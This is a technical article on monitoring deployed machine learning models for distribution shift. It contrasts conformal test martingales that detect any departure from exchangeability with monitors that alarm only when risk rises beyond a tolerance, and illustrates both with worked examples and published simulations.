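# Detecting harmful distribution shift versus detecting any departure from exchangeability

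## What are exchangeability, risk and harmful shift?

Distribution shift is a change in the data a machine learning model is used on after training and testing. For example, a hospital that uses a model to predict sepsis may start treating older patients, or a new strain of microbe may reach its wards. The error rate that the developers measured before release may then no longer hold, even though the model hasn't changed. People who run such models therefore monitor the incoming data, usually indefinitely, and want an alarm when something has gone wrong.

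Statisticians have built two kinds of alarm for distribution shift. One fires when the data show any change over time. The other fires only when the model's predictions have become worse by more than an amount the user set in advance. Both can rest on the same mathematics, a theory of fair bets, but they test different hypotheses.

### Exchangeable data

A sequence of random observations Z₁, …, Zₙ is exchangeable if its joint distribution is the same in every order. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an equivalent interpretation: once we know which values occurred, all n! orders of those values are equally likely. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if its first n observations are exchangeable for every n.

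Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) draws are exchangeable, but a short exchangeable sequence need not be i.i.d. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, yet an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. Angelopoulos and his co-authors also give an example with two binary variables, where 00 and 11 each have probability 1/8 and 01 and 10 each have probability 3/8. Swapping the variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but if the first is 0, the second has a 3/4 chance of being 1.

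For an infinite stream, assuming exchangeability is nearly the same as assuming independent draws from one fixed distribution. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) sets out de Finetti's theorem, which shows that an infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of sequences of such draws. For example, suppose someone picks a coin of unknown bias from a bag and tosses it forever. The observer only ever sees tosses of that one coin. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) therefore treats the two assumptions as the same for infinite data. They are also equivalent for testing, because a test with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm for every possible coin also has at most a 5% chance for a coin picked at random. Rejecting exchangeability on a long stream therefore means rejecting the idea that the data are independent draws from some fixed, unknown distribution.

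Exchangeability can fail in several ways. The distribution may change suddenly or drift over months. It may also stay constant in the long run while neighbouring observations resemble each other, as hourly temperatures do.

### Loss, risk and prediction sets

A loss scores one prediction against the true label. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A model's risk is its expected loss, which under this scoring is its error rate. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022), the source of the running example below, requires only that the loss be bounded, and here it always lies between 0 and 1. Without a bound, any finite sample could miss a very rare and very large loss, so the average observed loss would put no limit on the true risk.

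The source is the distribution on which the developers validated the model, and the target is the distribution of the data it receives in deployment. Developers can't know either risk exactly, so they have to estimate the source risk from a labelled sample kept out of training, and the target risk from deployment data as the true labels arrive. If the target keeps changing, there is no single target risk to estimate, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use the running risk, the average of the risks at all time steps so far.

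Some models output a prediction set, a set of candidate labels meant to contain the true one. Miscoverage is the rate at which the true label falls outside the set. It is also a risk, with a loss of 1 when the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise.

Conformal prediction is a general method for building such sets, and its guarantee relies on exchangeability. Suppose a developer has 999 labelled examples that the model never trained on. She gives each a nonconformity score, which measures how unusual the example is under the model. For a classifier, the score could be minus the probability assigned to the true label. She then finds the 900th smallest score. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score does not exceed that value. If the 999 examples and the new one are exchangeable, the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks (leaving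 ties aside), so the set contains the true label with probability 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the sets will then be large. After a shift, the argument about ranks no longer applies, and miscoverage may be above or below 10%.

### Kinds of shift, and two questions

X denotes the input and Y the true label. Researchers distinguish three kinds of shift by which part of the joint distribution of X and Y changes.

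- **Covariate shift:** the distribution of X changes and that of Y given X does not. A sepsis model sees more young adults than before, while the risk at each age stays the same.
- **Label shift:** the distribution of Y changes and that of X given Y does not. Flu season raises the share of patients with flu, whose symptoms are the usual ones.
- **Concept shift:** the distribution of Y given X changes. A new microbial strain makes sepsis more common in children whose records look just as they did last year.

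These categories describe the cause of a change but not its consequences. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *WATCH*, the source of the two sepsis cases, that a shift towards younger patients is benign because the training data contain plenty of them and their risk is low and easy to predict. A shift towards patients much older than any in the training data is also covariate shift, but it can ruin the predictions. Real changes also may not fit these categories. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that a disease's prevalence and symptoms can change at the same time, with the symptoms changing through mutations or partly effective drugs, and then neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption is true.

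So an operator can ask two questions about the same stream of data, whether the distribution has changed and whether the model's risk has risen above the source risk by more than a tolerance. The tolerance is the increase that the user accepts without an alarm. A shift is harmful if it raises the risk by more than the tolerance, and any other shift is benign, including one that lowers the risk. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) starts from the second question and defines harm as an excessive rise above the risk under nominal conditions.

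If the source sample and the target stream are exchangeable together, all their observations have the same distribution and hence the same expected loss, so there is no harm. Every harmful shift is therefore a departure from exchangeability, but many departures are not harmful, which is the main reason for the dispute about which alarm to use. Conformal test martingales are the main sequential tests of exchangeability. Prinster and colleagues, who build on them, accept that the standard versions can raise unnecessary alarms over a mild or benign shift.

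### Why ordinary tests fail under repeated checking

Whichever question the operator chooses, she will look at the data more than once, but a textbook test's false-alarm rate of 5% or 10% applies only to a single look at a sample size fixed in advance. Each further look adds another chance that noise will trigger a false alarm. Statisticians have complained about this since at least the 1940s, and Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, recall that Anscombe called the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion". With a typical test, a researcher who continues for long enough will almost surely reject a true hypothesis.

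Podkopaev and Ramdas measured the effect in a small simulation. They drew zeros and ones with mean 0.6 and computed a lower confidence bound for the mean, the sample average minus 1.28 standard errors. By the central limit theorem, this bound should exceed 0.6 in 10% of samples, and each such case counts as a false alarm. When they drew a fresh sample for each sample size between 20 and 1,000 and checked it once, the false alarm rate stayed at about 10%. They then generated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 draws, recomputed the bound as the data came in, and counted the sequences with at least one false alarm so far. That share soon passed 10%. A bound built from betting kept the rate within 10% under both ways of checking.

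The obvious repair is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 10% error among all the checks. If the checks never end, the shares must keep shrinking so that they still add up to 10%. Two ways of doing this were simulated, with a check after every 25 draws. In the first, the share halves each time. The required number of standard errors then grows about as fast as the standard error shrinks, so the margin stays at roughly 0.115. With a true mean of 0.6, the bound settles near 0.485 instead of approaching 0.6. In the second, the shares fall with the square of the check's number. The margin does shrink, but after 1,000 draws it is still about three times that of the uncorrected bound, and in the simulation this bound was looser than the betting bound throughout. The Bonferroni correction takes no account of the overlap between checks, although each sample contains the one before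 it.

### Test martingales and Ville's inequality

A better method starts from a bettor who stakes money against the null hypothesis, under which no alarm should sound. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair. The bettor starts with 1 unit and bets a fifth of her current wealth on heads at every toss, at even odds. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. If the coin is fair, the average factor is 1, so she can expect no gain. If it favours heads, her wealth tends to grow, so large wealth is evidence against fairness.

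Her wealth is a test martingale, which is a process M₀, M₁, M₂, … that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and satisfies E(Mₜ | the past) = Mₜ₋₁ when the null hypothesis is true. A test supermartingale satisfies the same conditions with ≤ instead of =, so its expected value may also decrease. The size of each bet may depend on everything seen so far, but not on the outcome she is betting on.

Ville's inequality, after the French mathematician Jean Ville, limits how often luck alone can make such a bettor rich. If M is a test supermartingale and α lies between 0 and 1, then under the null hypothesis

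P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α.

The proof is short. Let τ be the first time at which M reaches 1/α, and fix a horizon N. Suppose the bettor walks away at τ, or at N if τ has not come by then. No rule for walking away can turn fair or unfavourable bets into profitable ones (this is the optional stopping theorem), so her expected final wealth is at most 1. That wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/α whenever τ ≤ N. Therefore

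1 ≥ E(final wealth) ≥ (1/α) · P(τ ≤ N),

and P(τ ≤ N) ≤ α. The bound is the same for every N, so it also holds for the probability that M ever reaches 1/α.

The inequality gives a sequential test that raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. The operator can check after every observation and stop or continue as long as she likes, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%.

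The guarantee is often stricter than it needs to be, because wealth usually jumps past 1/α instead of landing on it and because a supermartingale can drift down. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) accounts for the expected losses from downward drift and derives thresholds below 1/α for users who commit to a final date. Users who continue past that date may lose the protection against false alarms, so the lower thresholds are hard to use for a monitor with no planned end.

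### How long an alarm takes

Control of false alarms would be worthless if true alarms never came. Wealth is a product of factors, so its logarithm is a sum, and over many observations that sum grows at a steady average rate g. The alarm sounds when log wealth reaches ln(1/α). Hence the rule of thumb:

time to alarm ≈ ln(1/α) / g.

If the coin in the example lands heads 60% of the time, g = 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020. With α = 0.05, the rule gives 3.00/0.0201, or about 149 tosses. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) reports a simulation of nearly the same test, with an alarm at 20 and the added rule that the tester gives up if wealth falls to 0.05. Over 10,000 runs, the test took an average of 139.3 tosses. The best conventional test with comparable error rates uses 280 tosses.

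The rate g depends on the bets as well as on the data. A bettor who stakes half her wealth on each toss of this coin has g = 0.6 ln 1.5 + 0.4 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.034, so her wealth shrinks toward zero in the long run even though she is right about the bias. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan, 2025) shows that, for a broad class of betting tests, a strategy that learns from past data can reach the highest possible g without knowing the true distribution. Its expected time to alarm is then close to ln(1/α)/g for small α, and no other strategy in the class does better.

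Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a matching limit for all tests that control false alarms at every time and are certain to raise an alarm eventually. In their result, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the nearest one that the null hypothesis allows replaces g. This divergence measures how fast the log-likelihood ratio between two distributions grows per observation.

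Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 lengthens the wait by about half, but a smaller effect can lengthen it much more. For normal data with unit variance, a shift of size Δ in the mean gives a divergence of Δ²/2, so a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect. Agrawal and colleagues also show that the rule underestimates the wait close to the null hypothesis, where an extra factor grows very slowly as the distance to the null shrinks. Both results assume independent draws from one distribution. In deployment, the rule is best read as an estimate of how long detection takes once a stable shift is in place.

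### A running example

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a toy problem in which we can calculate by hand exactly when a shift becomes harmful. Each observation is a point in the plane. Points in each class follow a normal distribution with unit variance, centred on the first axis at −1 for class 0 and +1 for class 1. The second axis carries no information about the class. In the source distribution, 25% of points belong to class 1, and the classifier is the best possible for that mix.

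Its rule follows from Bayes' theorem. A point with first coordinate x is e²ˣ times as likely under class 1 as under class 0. Class 0 is three times as common at the source, so the classifier should answer "class 1" only when e²ˣ ≥ 3, that is, when x ≥ (ln 3)/2 ≈ 0.549. A class 0 point lies beyond this threshold with probability 0.061, and a class 1 point falls short of it with probability 0.326. If the share of class 1 in the target is π, the error rate is

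0.061 · (1 − π) + 0.326 · π ≈ 0.061 + 0.265 π.

In a pure label shift, the share π changes while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The error rate then rises by 0.265 · (π − 0.25). In the paper, a rise of 0.05 counts as significant, so the shift becomes harmful when π reaches about 44%.

| Share of class 1 | Error rate | Change from source | Status at tolerance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
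| 10% | 0.087 | −0.040 | benign |
| 25% (source) | 0.127 | 0 | no shift |
| 44% | 0.177 | +0.050 | boundary |
| 75% | 0.260 | +0.133 | harmful |

A fall in the share from 25% to 10% changes the distribution, so an alarm for any change should fire. An alarm for harm should not, because the classifier now makes fewer mistakes than it did at the source. The classifier is no longer the best one for the data, since one tuned for a 10% share would have an error rate of about 0.070. This does not count as harm here, because harm is measured against the model's own performance at the source.

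At a share of 75%, however, retraining would remove about half of the 0.260 error rate. That half comes from a misplaced threshold, because by symmetry the best classifier for that mix would again have an error rate of 0.127.

The harm from a shift also depends on how far apart the classes are. In another example from the same paper, the centres are at −2 and +2, and the share of class 1 falls from 70% to 30%. By the same calculation, the error rate rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%, well within the tolerance.

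## What does an exchangeability test detect?

The standard sequential test of exchangeability is the conformal test martingale. It converts each new observation into a number that is pure noise if the data are exchangeable, and a bettor stakes money that it isn't noise. According to the notes in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Vladimir Vovk proved the theorem behind the test in 2002 and introduced the test with co-authors a year later.

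### From a score to an alarm

The user first picks a nonconformity score. Vovk (2019) explains in *Testing randomness* that almost any machine learning algorithm can supply one. For handwritten digits, he divides the distance from an image to the nearest image with the same label by the distance to the nearest image with a different label. A high ratio means the image looks more like some other digit. For a regression model, the score can be the size of the error. The simplest score for a classifier is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

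The second step turns scores into ranks. After n observations with scores α₁, …, αₙ, the p-value of the latest one is

pₙ = (number of scores above αₙ + θₙ · number of scores equal to αₙ) / n,

where θₙ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, and the counts include the latest observation itself. A small p-value means that few observations look stranger than this one.

For example, suppose a classifier has made 13 errors in 100 predictions. If the latest prediction is an error, no score is higher and 13 are equal, so its p-value falls at random between 0 and 0.13. If it is correct, 13 scores are higher and 87 are equal, so its p-value falls at random between 0.13 and 1. When order carries no information, the latest prediction is one of the 13 errors with probability 0.13, so the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Successive p-values are also independent,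 by Vovk's theorem.

In the third step, the bettor chooses a betting function f before each p-value appears. The function is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. Her wealth is multiplied by f(pₙ). Under exchangeability the expected factor is 1, so her wealth is a test martingale. If the alarm is raised when her wealth reaches 1/α, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, by Ville's inequality.

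The test bets on p-values because a bet placed directly on the data can't work. Suppose the data are coin tosses, and a bet multiplies wealth by h on heads and by t on tails. If the coin lands heads with probability b, the bet is fair only if bh + (1 − b)t = 1. Exchangeability allows every b, so the bet has to be fair for all of them, which forces h = t = 1, so wealth never changes. The same is true for richer data, as Vovk and *Betting on Moments* (2026) both point out. P-values avoid the problem because their distribution under exchangeability is the same for every b. But the bettor has to choose each bet using only past p-values, not the data behind them.

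Researchers have proposed several betting functions. The oldest is the power bet f(p) = εp^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1, which increases the capital when p is small. The simple mixture averages the resulting capital over all values of ε. Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012) observe in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* that this mixture grows only if the stream produces many small p-values. Their own plug-in bet estimates the density of past p-values and uses it as f, so its capital can grow under any lasting departure from uniformity. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) use the Simple Jumper in *Retrain or not retrain*. It divides the capital among three functions, 1 − (p − ½), 1 and 1 + (p − ½), which bet on small p-values, on nothing and on large p-values respectively. At each step it redistributes 1% of the capital equally among them.

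Vovk shows that the best betting function is the true density of the p-values. With this function, log wealth grows on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that density from the uniform density. This growth rate is positive for any non-uniform density, whether the p-values tend to be too small or too large.

### The score decides which changes count

A conformal test martingale can respond only to changes that affect the score. Suppose that in the two-Gaussian example the second coordinate of every point drifts upwards. The classifier ignores that coordinate, so its error rate stays at 0.127. With the right-or-wrong score, the p-values remain uniform and wealth does not tend to grow. If the score were instead the distance to the nearest training point, the same drift would soon trigger an alarm.

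Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove more generally that a score can't increase the divergence between the old and new distributions. It preserves all of that divergence only if it carries the same information as the likelihood ratio of the new distribution to the old. An operator who doesn't know what change is coming can't specify that score in advance, so she has to learn it from the data or accept that some changes will be hard to detect.

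### An alarm for an improvement

A score built from the model's errors does not respond to changes that leave the errors unchanged. It can still cause benign alarms, because it responds to a fall in the error rate as well as a rise.

We can work this out for the running example. Suppose that the operator compares each new observation with a large, fixed source sample, using the right-or-wrong score. An error then gives a p-value between 0 and 0.127, and a correct answer gives one between 0.127 and 1. If the target error rate is q, the density of the p-values is q/0.127 on the first interval and (1 − q)/0.873 on the second. The best bet uses these two values as its payoffs, and log wealth grows per label by

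g = q ln(q/0.127) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.873).

With α = 0.01, the alarm sounds when log wealth reaches ln 100 ≈ 4.61, so the expected time to alarm is about 4.61/g.

| Share of class 1 in the target | Error rate | Factor after an error | Factor after a right answer | g | Labels to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.087 | 0.69 | 1.05 | 0.008 | about 580 |
| 75% | 0.260 | 2.04 | 0.85 | 0.064 | about 72 |

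In the first row the model has improved by four percentage points, and the test still raises an alarm after about 580 labels. The alarm correctly signals a departure from exchangeability, but it is a nuisance to an operator who only wants to hear about harm. In both rows it means only that wealth has reached 100 and that the data are not exchangeable with the source, so she has to look at the errors separately to learn whether the model is better or worse.

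The calculation assumes that the bettor uses the best bet from the start, but she doesn't need to know the direction of the change. If she puts half of her capital on each of the two bets in the table, she always has at least half the wealth she would have had by putting it all on the better one. This lowers her log wealth by at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is equivalent to about 88 extra labels for the improvement and 11 for the harmful shift.

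Other bets would change the result more. The simple mixture only bets on small p-values, which become rarer when the model improves, so it should lose money in the first row. The Simple Jumper can bet in both directions, but its straight-line bets fit these p-values poorly. Even with the best stakes, such bets gain only about 0.0025 per label from the improvement, so an alarm would take at least 1,800 labels on average.

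The fixed source sample is also an idealisation. Prinster and colleagues note that the reference data can either stay fixed or absorb past test points. In the construction above, the reference absorbs every observation, which makes the p-values exactly independent. If the reference stays fixed, any chance error in the source sample affects every later comparison. Suppose the error rate in a sample of 1,000 points is one standard error away from the true rate. A bettor who learns this discrepancy gains about 0.0005 per label and would raise an alarm after perhaps ten or twenty thousand labels, even without any shift. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, accordingly labels its fixed-reference wealth paths as illustrative.

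### Five simulations with a growing reference

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the version with a growing reference on the same two-Gaussian problem. Their score adds up the probabilities of all labels that the classifier considers no more likely than the true one. With two classes, every correct answer gets a score of 1, and every error gets the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. Low scores count as unusual, so confident mistakes produce small p-values. They used the simple mixture as the bet and ran each of five scenarios 50 times.

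| Scenario | Share of class 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift from the start | 75% throughout | wealth does not grow |
| Harmful shift after a warm start | 25% for 100 points, then 75% | a small fraction of runs detect it |
| Slow benign drift | 10% to 45%, up 5 points every 75 observations | little power, paths much like the next row |
| Slow harmful drift | 50% to 85%, up 5 points every 75 observations | little power, paths much like the previous row |
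| Sharp harmful drift | 10% to 90%, up 20 points every 150 observations | consistently detected |

The first result follows from the definition. The stream comes entirely from the shifted distribution, so its observations are exchangeable among themselves. The classifier is wrong 26% of the time from the first label onwards, and the order of the data contains no evidence that its error rate used to be 13%. A test without source data can't detect a shift that was complete before monitoring began.

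The similarity between the two slow drifts has a related explanation. The error rate rises from 0.087 to 0.180 in the benign case and from 0.193 to 0.286 in the harmful one. Both are a rise of 0.093, spread over 600 observations. The test compares each observation with earlier ones in the same stream, and on that comparison the two drifts are nearly the same. What separates them is their position relative to the source error rate of 0.127, which isn't an input to the test. (The last step of the benign drift is just beyond the harm boundary of 44%, but the running risk is only about 0.134 at the end.)

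Podkopaev and Ramdas conclude that a score can make a conformal test martingale reflect worsening performance, but that it is hard to build in a judgement of how bad a change is. The slow-drift results support this conclusion. The simulations are weaker evidence for the complaint that exchangeability tests keep raising alarms over harmless change, because the benign drift did not produce many alarms and the most striking failures were harmful shifts that the test missed. They are stronger evidence that the test has low power and fails to distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones.

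They also cover only one score and one simple betting rule. That rule bets only in the direction of harm, so it could not have shown the improvement alarm calculated above. A two-sided or plug-in bet might have behaved differently in all four scenarios that contain a change.

### Why the evidence fades

The poor result after the warm start comes partly from the growing reference. The first shifted observations stand out against 100 source points. As more of them arrive, they join the reference, so new observations increasingly resemble the data they are compared with. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes the departure from uniformity as transient for this reason.

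With the right-or-wrong score, we can estimate the total evidence available. Immediately after the jump from 25% to 75%, the best possible bet gains 0.064 in log wealth per label. After 100 shifted labels, half of the reference is shifted and the best bet gains only 0.013. A bettor who always made the best bet and continued forever would gain about 5.3 in total, barely more than the 4.6 required for an alarm at α = 0.01. A bettor who has to learn the right bet will gain less, and many runs will never reach the threshold. The available evidence is proportional to the number of source points, so a warm start of 1,000 points would have provided about ten times as much.

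Bhattacharyya and Ramdas formalize the same observation as an impossibility theorem. If the change happens at a fixed time and the stream continues, the pre-change observations become a negligible share of the sample. They therefore study detection when the change comes later and later, so that the number of pre-change observations also grows.

Wealth can even fall after a harmful shift, because a bet that no longer fits the p-values loses money. Suppose the bettor keeps the payoffs of 2.04 and 0.85 from the table after the p-values have become uniform again. The average factor is 1, but the average logarithm is −0.053, so her wealth typically shrinks by about 5% per label. The evidence against exchangeability then seems to weaken, although the model is as bad as before. This reversal doesn't affect an operator who acts when wealth first crosses the threshold, but it can mislead one who treats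 the current level of wealth as a measure of the model's condition.

Test martingales also lose wealth before any change occurs. When Vovk ran a conformal test martingale on 9,298 handwritten digits in their original order, its wealth reached 4.7 × 10¹⁸. On the same digits in random order, it ended at 0.014, so after a later shift the martingale would first have had to recover that loss. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct cases in which the resulting detection delay is proportional to the length of the period before the change.

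### The case for retraining when exchangeability fails

Most guarantees for prediction algorithms assume independent draws from one distribution. Vovk therefore argues for testing whether this assumption still holds after deployment. As soon as it fails, he writes, "it is wise to retrain the predictor." *Retrain or not retrain* develops this into a monitoring scheme. It proposes running a test martingale alongside the deployed model and treating a loss of exchangeability as a signal to retrain.

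In their main example, Vovk and colleagues trained several models on quality ratings of 3,299 white wines and applied them to either 1,599 other white wines or 1,599 red ones. For the tests, they divided the training set into three folds, trained on two, and ran the martingale on the third fold followed by the new wines. About 1,100 source examples therefore preceded the change, far more than the 100 in the warm-start simulation. With a random forest and the signed error (true rating minus prediction) as the score, wealth began to climb steeply soon after the first red wine and reached about 10⁷⁰.

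A second experiment had 1,000 repetitions, each with 1,000 white wines for training, 1,000 more as the reference and then 1,000 red wines. The table gives the median number of red wines before wealth exceeded 100.

| Model | Score: signed error | Score: absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 55 | 88 |
| Random forest | 70 | 222 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92 | 192 |
| Support vector regression | 156 | 720 |

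The average absolute error measures the models' accuracy, but the absolute error is the slower score for every model. The fastest score in the experiment was the distance to the nearest training wine, with a median of 29. It was fast because it is sensitive to any kind of change. It ignores the labels and predictions, so it can't distinguish red wines that a model rates badly from those it rates well. The evidence also faded in one fold with the absolute error as the score. Wealth stopped growing after roughly 900 red wines, and the authors remark that the red wines had become "a new normal."

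Vovk and colleagues write that if a model still predicts well under a moderate covariate shift, a score based on its errors will not respond. They consider this reasonable because the model doesn't need retraining. They also report that their tests detect lost exchangeability "best in situations where it matters most", since the multilayer perceptron lost the most accuracy on red wine and its martingale grew the fastest. This partly answers the complaint about benign alarms, but the evidence comes from a single dataset with a shift that hurt the models, so we can't learn from it what happens when a shift makes the errors smaller.

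Their final schemes are designed to keep unnecessary retraining rare. They run three martingales, one for each fold, and retrain when two of them reach 100. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1.5%. Because wealth decays while there is no sign of change, they add a second rule that compares current wealth with its earlier values, so that a late change can be detected before the martingale recovers all its past losses. They recommend one version of this rule for a fixed retraining schedule and a planned lifespan of a million observations. With that version, the total probability of a false alarm is at most 3%.

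All these error rates are for exchangeable data, so they don't measure how often the schemes would retrain a model after a harmless change. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that unnecessary alarms cause delays and can add substantially to the cost of running a model, and they would retrain only once its risk has clearly risen. Prinster and colleagues seek a compromise, using weighted martingales that adapt to mild shifts in the inputs.

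Vovk and colleagues advise the operator to choose carefully which observations enter the test, and say she can add them in randomly shuffled batches "in order not to violate exchangeability for irrelevant reasons." Shuffling hides patterns within a batch, such as the difference between morning and evening users, but not differences between batches.

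## Are real streams ever exchangeable, and does it matter when they are not?

An operator who retrains her model whenever exchangeability fails will retrain it often if exchangeability fails often. The case against using an exchangeability test as the alarm starts from this point and runs as follows:

1. Real data streams are almost never exchangeable.
2. A test with power against the way in which a stream departs from exchangeability will eventually raise an alarm.
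3. Many of these departures do no harm.
4. An exchangeability alarm is therefore a poor trigger for costly action.

How much an alarm about a harmless shift matters depends on what the alarm triggers. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives stopping a production line and denying loans by default as examples. If an alarm only makes an engineer look at a chart, a few alarms about harmless shifts matter little.

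### Why real streams are not exchangeable

Any pattern in time breaks exchangeability, and daily and yearly cycles are the most familiar ones. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) analyzed half-hourly records of electricity prices, demand and transfers in two Australian states over two and a half years. The paper used only the hours from 9:00 to 12:00 to remove the daily cycle, but the data still drifted.

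Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues note in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022) that many climate and financial data are autocorrelated, meaning that neighbouring observations resemble each other. The population being sampled may also change over time. On a US election night, when a county reports its votes may depend on its time zone and size, so the counties that report early are not a random sample.

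A model's own decisions can also change the data. Timans and colleagues cite an argument that an effective model should affect the world, which would make a shift a sign of success. For example, if doctors treat every patient a sepsis model flags and the treatment works, fewer flagged patients develop sepsis, so the relation between their records and the outcome changes. The measured error rate also rises, because flagged patients who stay healthy count as errors. Either kind of alarm could therefore sound even though the patients are better off.

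Researchers have also measured departures from exchangeability directly by running conformal test martingales on a dataset in its original order and then on a shuffled copy. Shuffling makes the data exchangeable and changes nothing else, so any large difference in wealth comes from the order. In the table below, the first and last rows are from Vovk and the others are from Fedorova and colleagues.

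| Dataset | Observations | Bet | Final wealth, original order | Final wealth, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS handwritten digits | 9,298 | power bets that change over time | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ | 0.014 |
| USPS handwritten digits | 9,298 | simple mixture | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | about 0.01 |
| USPS handwritten digits | 9,298 | plug-in | 3.9 × 10⁸ | about 0.01 |
| Statlog satellite images | 6,435 | simple mixture | 560 | about 0.01 |
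| Statlog satellite images | 6,435 | plug-in | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | about 0.01 |
| Absences at a Brazilian courier company | 740 | histogram of past p-values | 100.5 | 0.008 |

The evidence against exchangeability is overwhelming for the digits and the satellite images. Bartels's ratio test, a conventional one-off test, gives a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ for the digits. The evidence is weaker for the absences, where wealth only just passed 100 with the settings in the table, although another choice of settings took it to about 3,400. With every choice Vovk tried, the evidence appeared only after the 650th of the 740 absences.

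### Why a small departure is enough

An exchangeability test has no tolerance for small departures, so even a slight one can eventually lead it to reject. Suppose the bettor's log wealth grows by only 0.001 per observation. At α = 0.01, the test rejects when her log wealth reaches ln(1/α) ≈ 4.605, which takes about 4,600 observations. That is about three months for a model that scores 50 patients a day and under eight minutes for one that answers ten requests a second.

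In the running example, a bettor with a large, fixed source sample gains 0.001 per label if the error rate rises from 12.7% to about 14.2%, which is less than a third of the 5-point tolerance. Dependence can produce the same gain with no change in risk. If scores are normally distributed and each depends only on the one before, the best bet gains −½ ln(1 − r²) per observation, where r is the correlation between neighbouring scores. This equals 0.001 when r is about 0.045. Detection would take somewhat longer than these rates imply in both cases, because the bettor has to learn which bet to make.

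The departure also has to last. With a growing reference, a small, harmless jump may never cause an alarm, but cycles and autocorrelation provide evidence for as long as they continue.

A bet can miss even a strong departure if it doesn't suit that departure. If the satellite dataset had ended after its first 1,000 images, the plug-in bet would have finished with 3.74 × 10¹⁵ and the simple mixture with 0.013, although both used the same p-values. An operator using the simple mixture would have seen no sign of a departure for which the plug-in bet had found overwhelming evidence. The claim that a test with power will eventually raise an alarm is therefore close to true by definition, and the practical question is which departures a given test has power against.

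### A stream with clustered misses

Some departures from exchangeability leave the risk exactly where it was. Suppose that a model's prediction sets miss the true label 10% of the time, but the misses come in clusters. After a miss, the next set misses with probability 50%. After a hit, it misses with probability 1/18, or about 5.6%. The long-run miss rate m then satisfies

m = 0.5 · m + (1/18) · (1 − m),

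which gives m = 0.1. If the first set also misses with probability 10%, the same is true of every later set, so miscoverage is 10% at every time step and never changes.

The stream is nevertheless far from exchangeable. The sequence miss, miss, hit has probability 0.1 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.025, while miss, hit, miss has probability 0.1 · 0.5 · 0.056 ≈ 0.0028. Both contain two misses and one hit, so exchangeability would make them equally likely.

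A bettor can exploit this clustering. With the right-or-wrong score and a large reference, a miss gives a p-value below 0.1 and a hit gives one above it. After each miss, she chooses a bet that multiplies her wealth by 5 if the next set misses and by 0.56 if it doesn't. After each hit, the best factors are 0.56 for a miss and 1.05 for another hit. Her log wealth grows by 0.063 per observation on average, so with α = 0.01 she raises an alarm after about 73 observations. The harmless clustering therefore triggers an alarm about as quickly as the serious failure in the previous section, where the error rate doubled from 12.7% to 26% and an alarm took about 72 labels.

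However, the usual bets would not detect the clustering. In the long run the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the plug-in bet has nothing to exploit and the simple mixture slowly loses money. To profit, the bettor has to use the order of past p-values as well as their overall distribution. The argument against exchangeability alarms therefore applies more strongly to tests that can detect serial dependence than to the simpler tests in common use.

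Not every user would call this stream harmless. The average miscoverage stays at 10%, but the conditional risk is 50% after every miss, so a user may get several bad predictions in a row. The number of misses in 1,000 observations also varies more, with a standard deviation of about 15, compared with 9.5 for independent misses. A developer could improve the prediction sets by using the last outcome to help predict the next one. The alarm would have detected this dependence between outcomes, even though the average risk had not risen.

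### How much coverage can a departure cost?

A coverage guarantee can weaken gradually when exchangeability fails. Barber and colleagues bounded how much coverage conformal prediction can lose, without assuming anything about the distribution of the data.

Let Z be the sequence of n calibration points followed by the new point, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence after the new point and the i-th calibration point have traded places. Write R(Z) for the nonconformity scores of Z. The total variation distance d_TV between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the user fixes weights w₁, …, wₙ between 0 and 1 in advance, then

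lost coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ · d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)) / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

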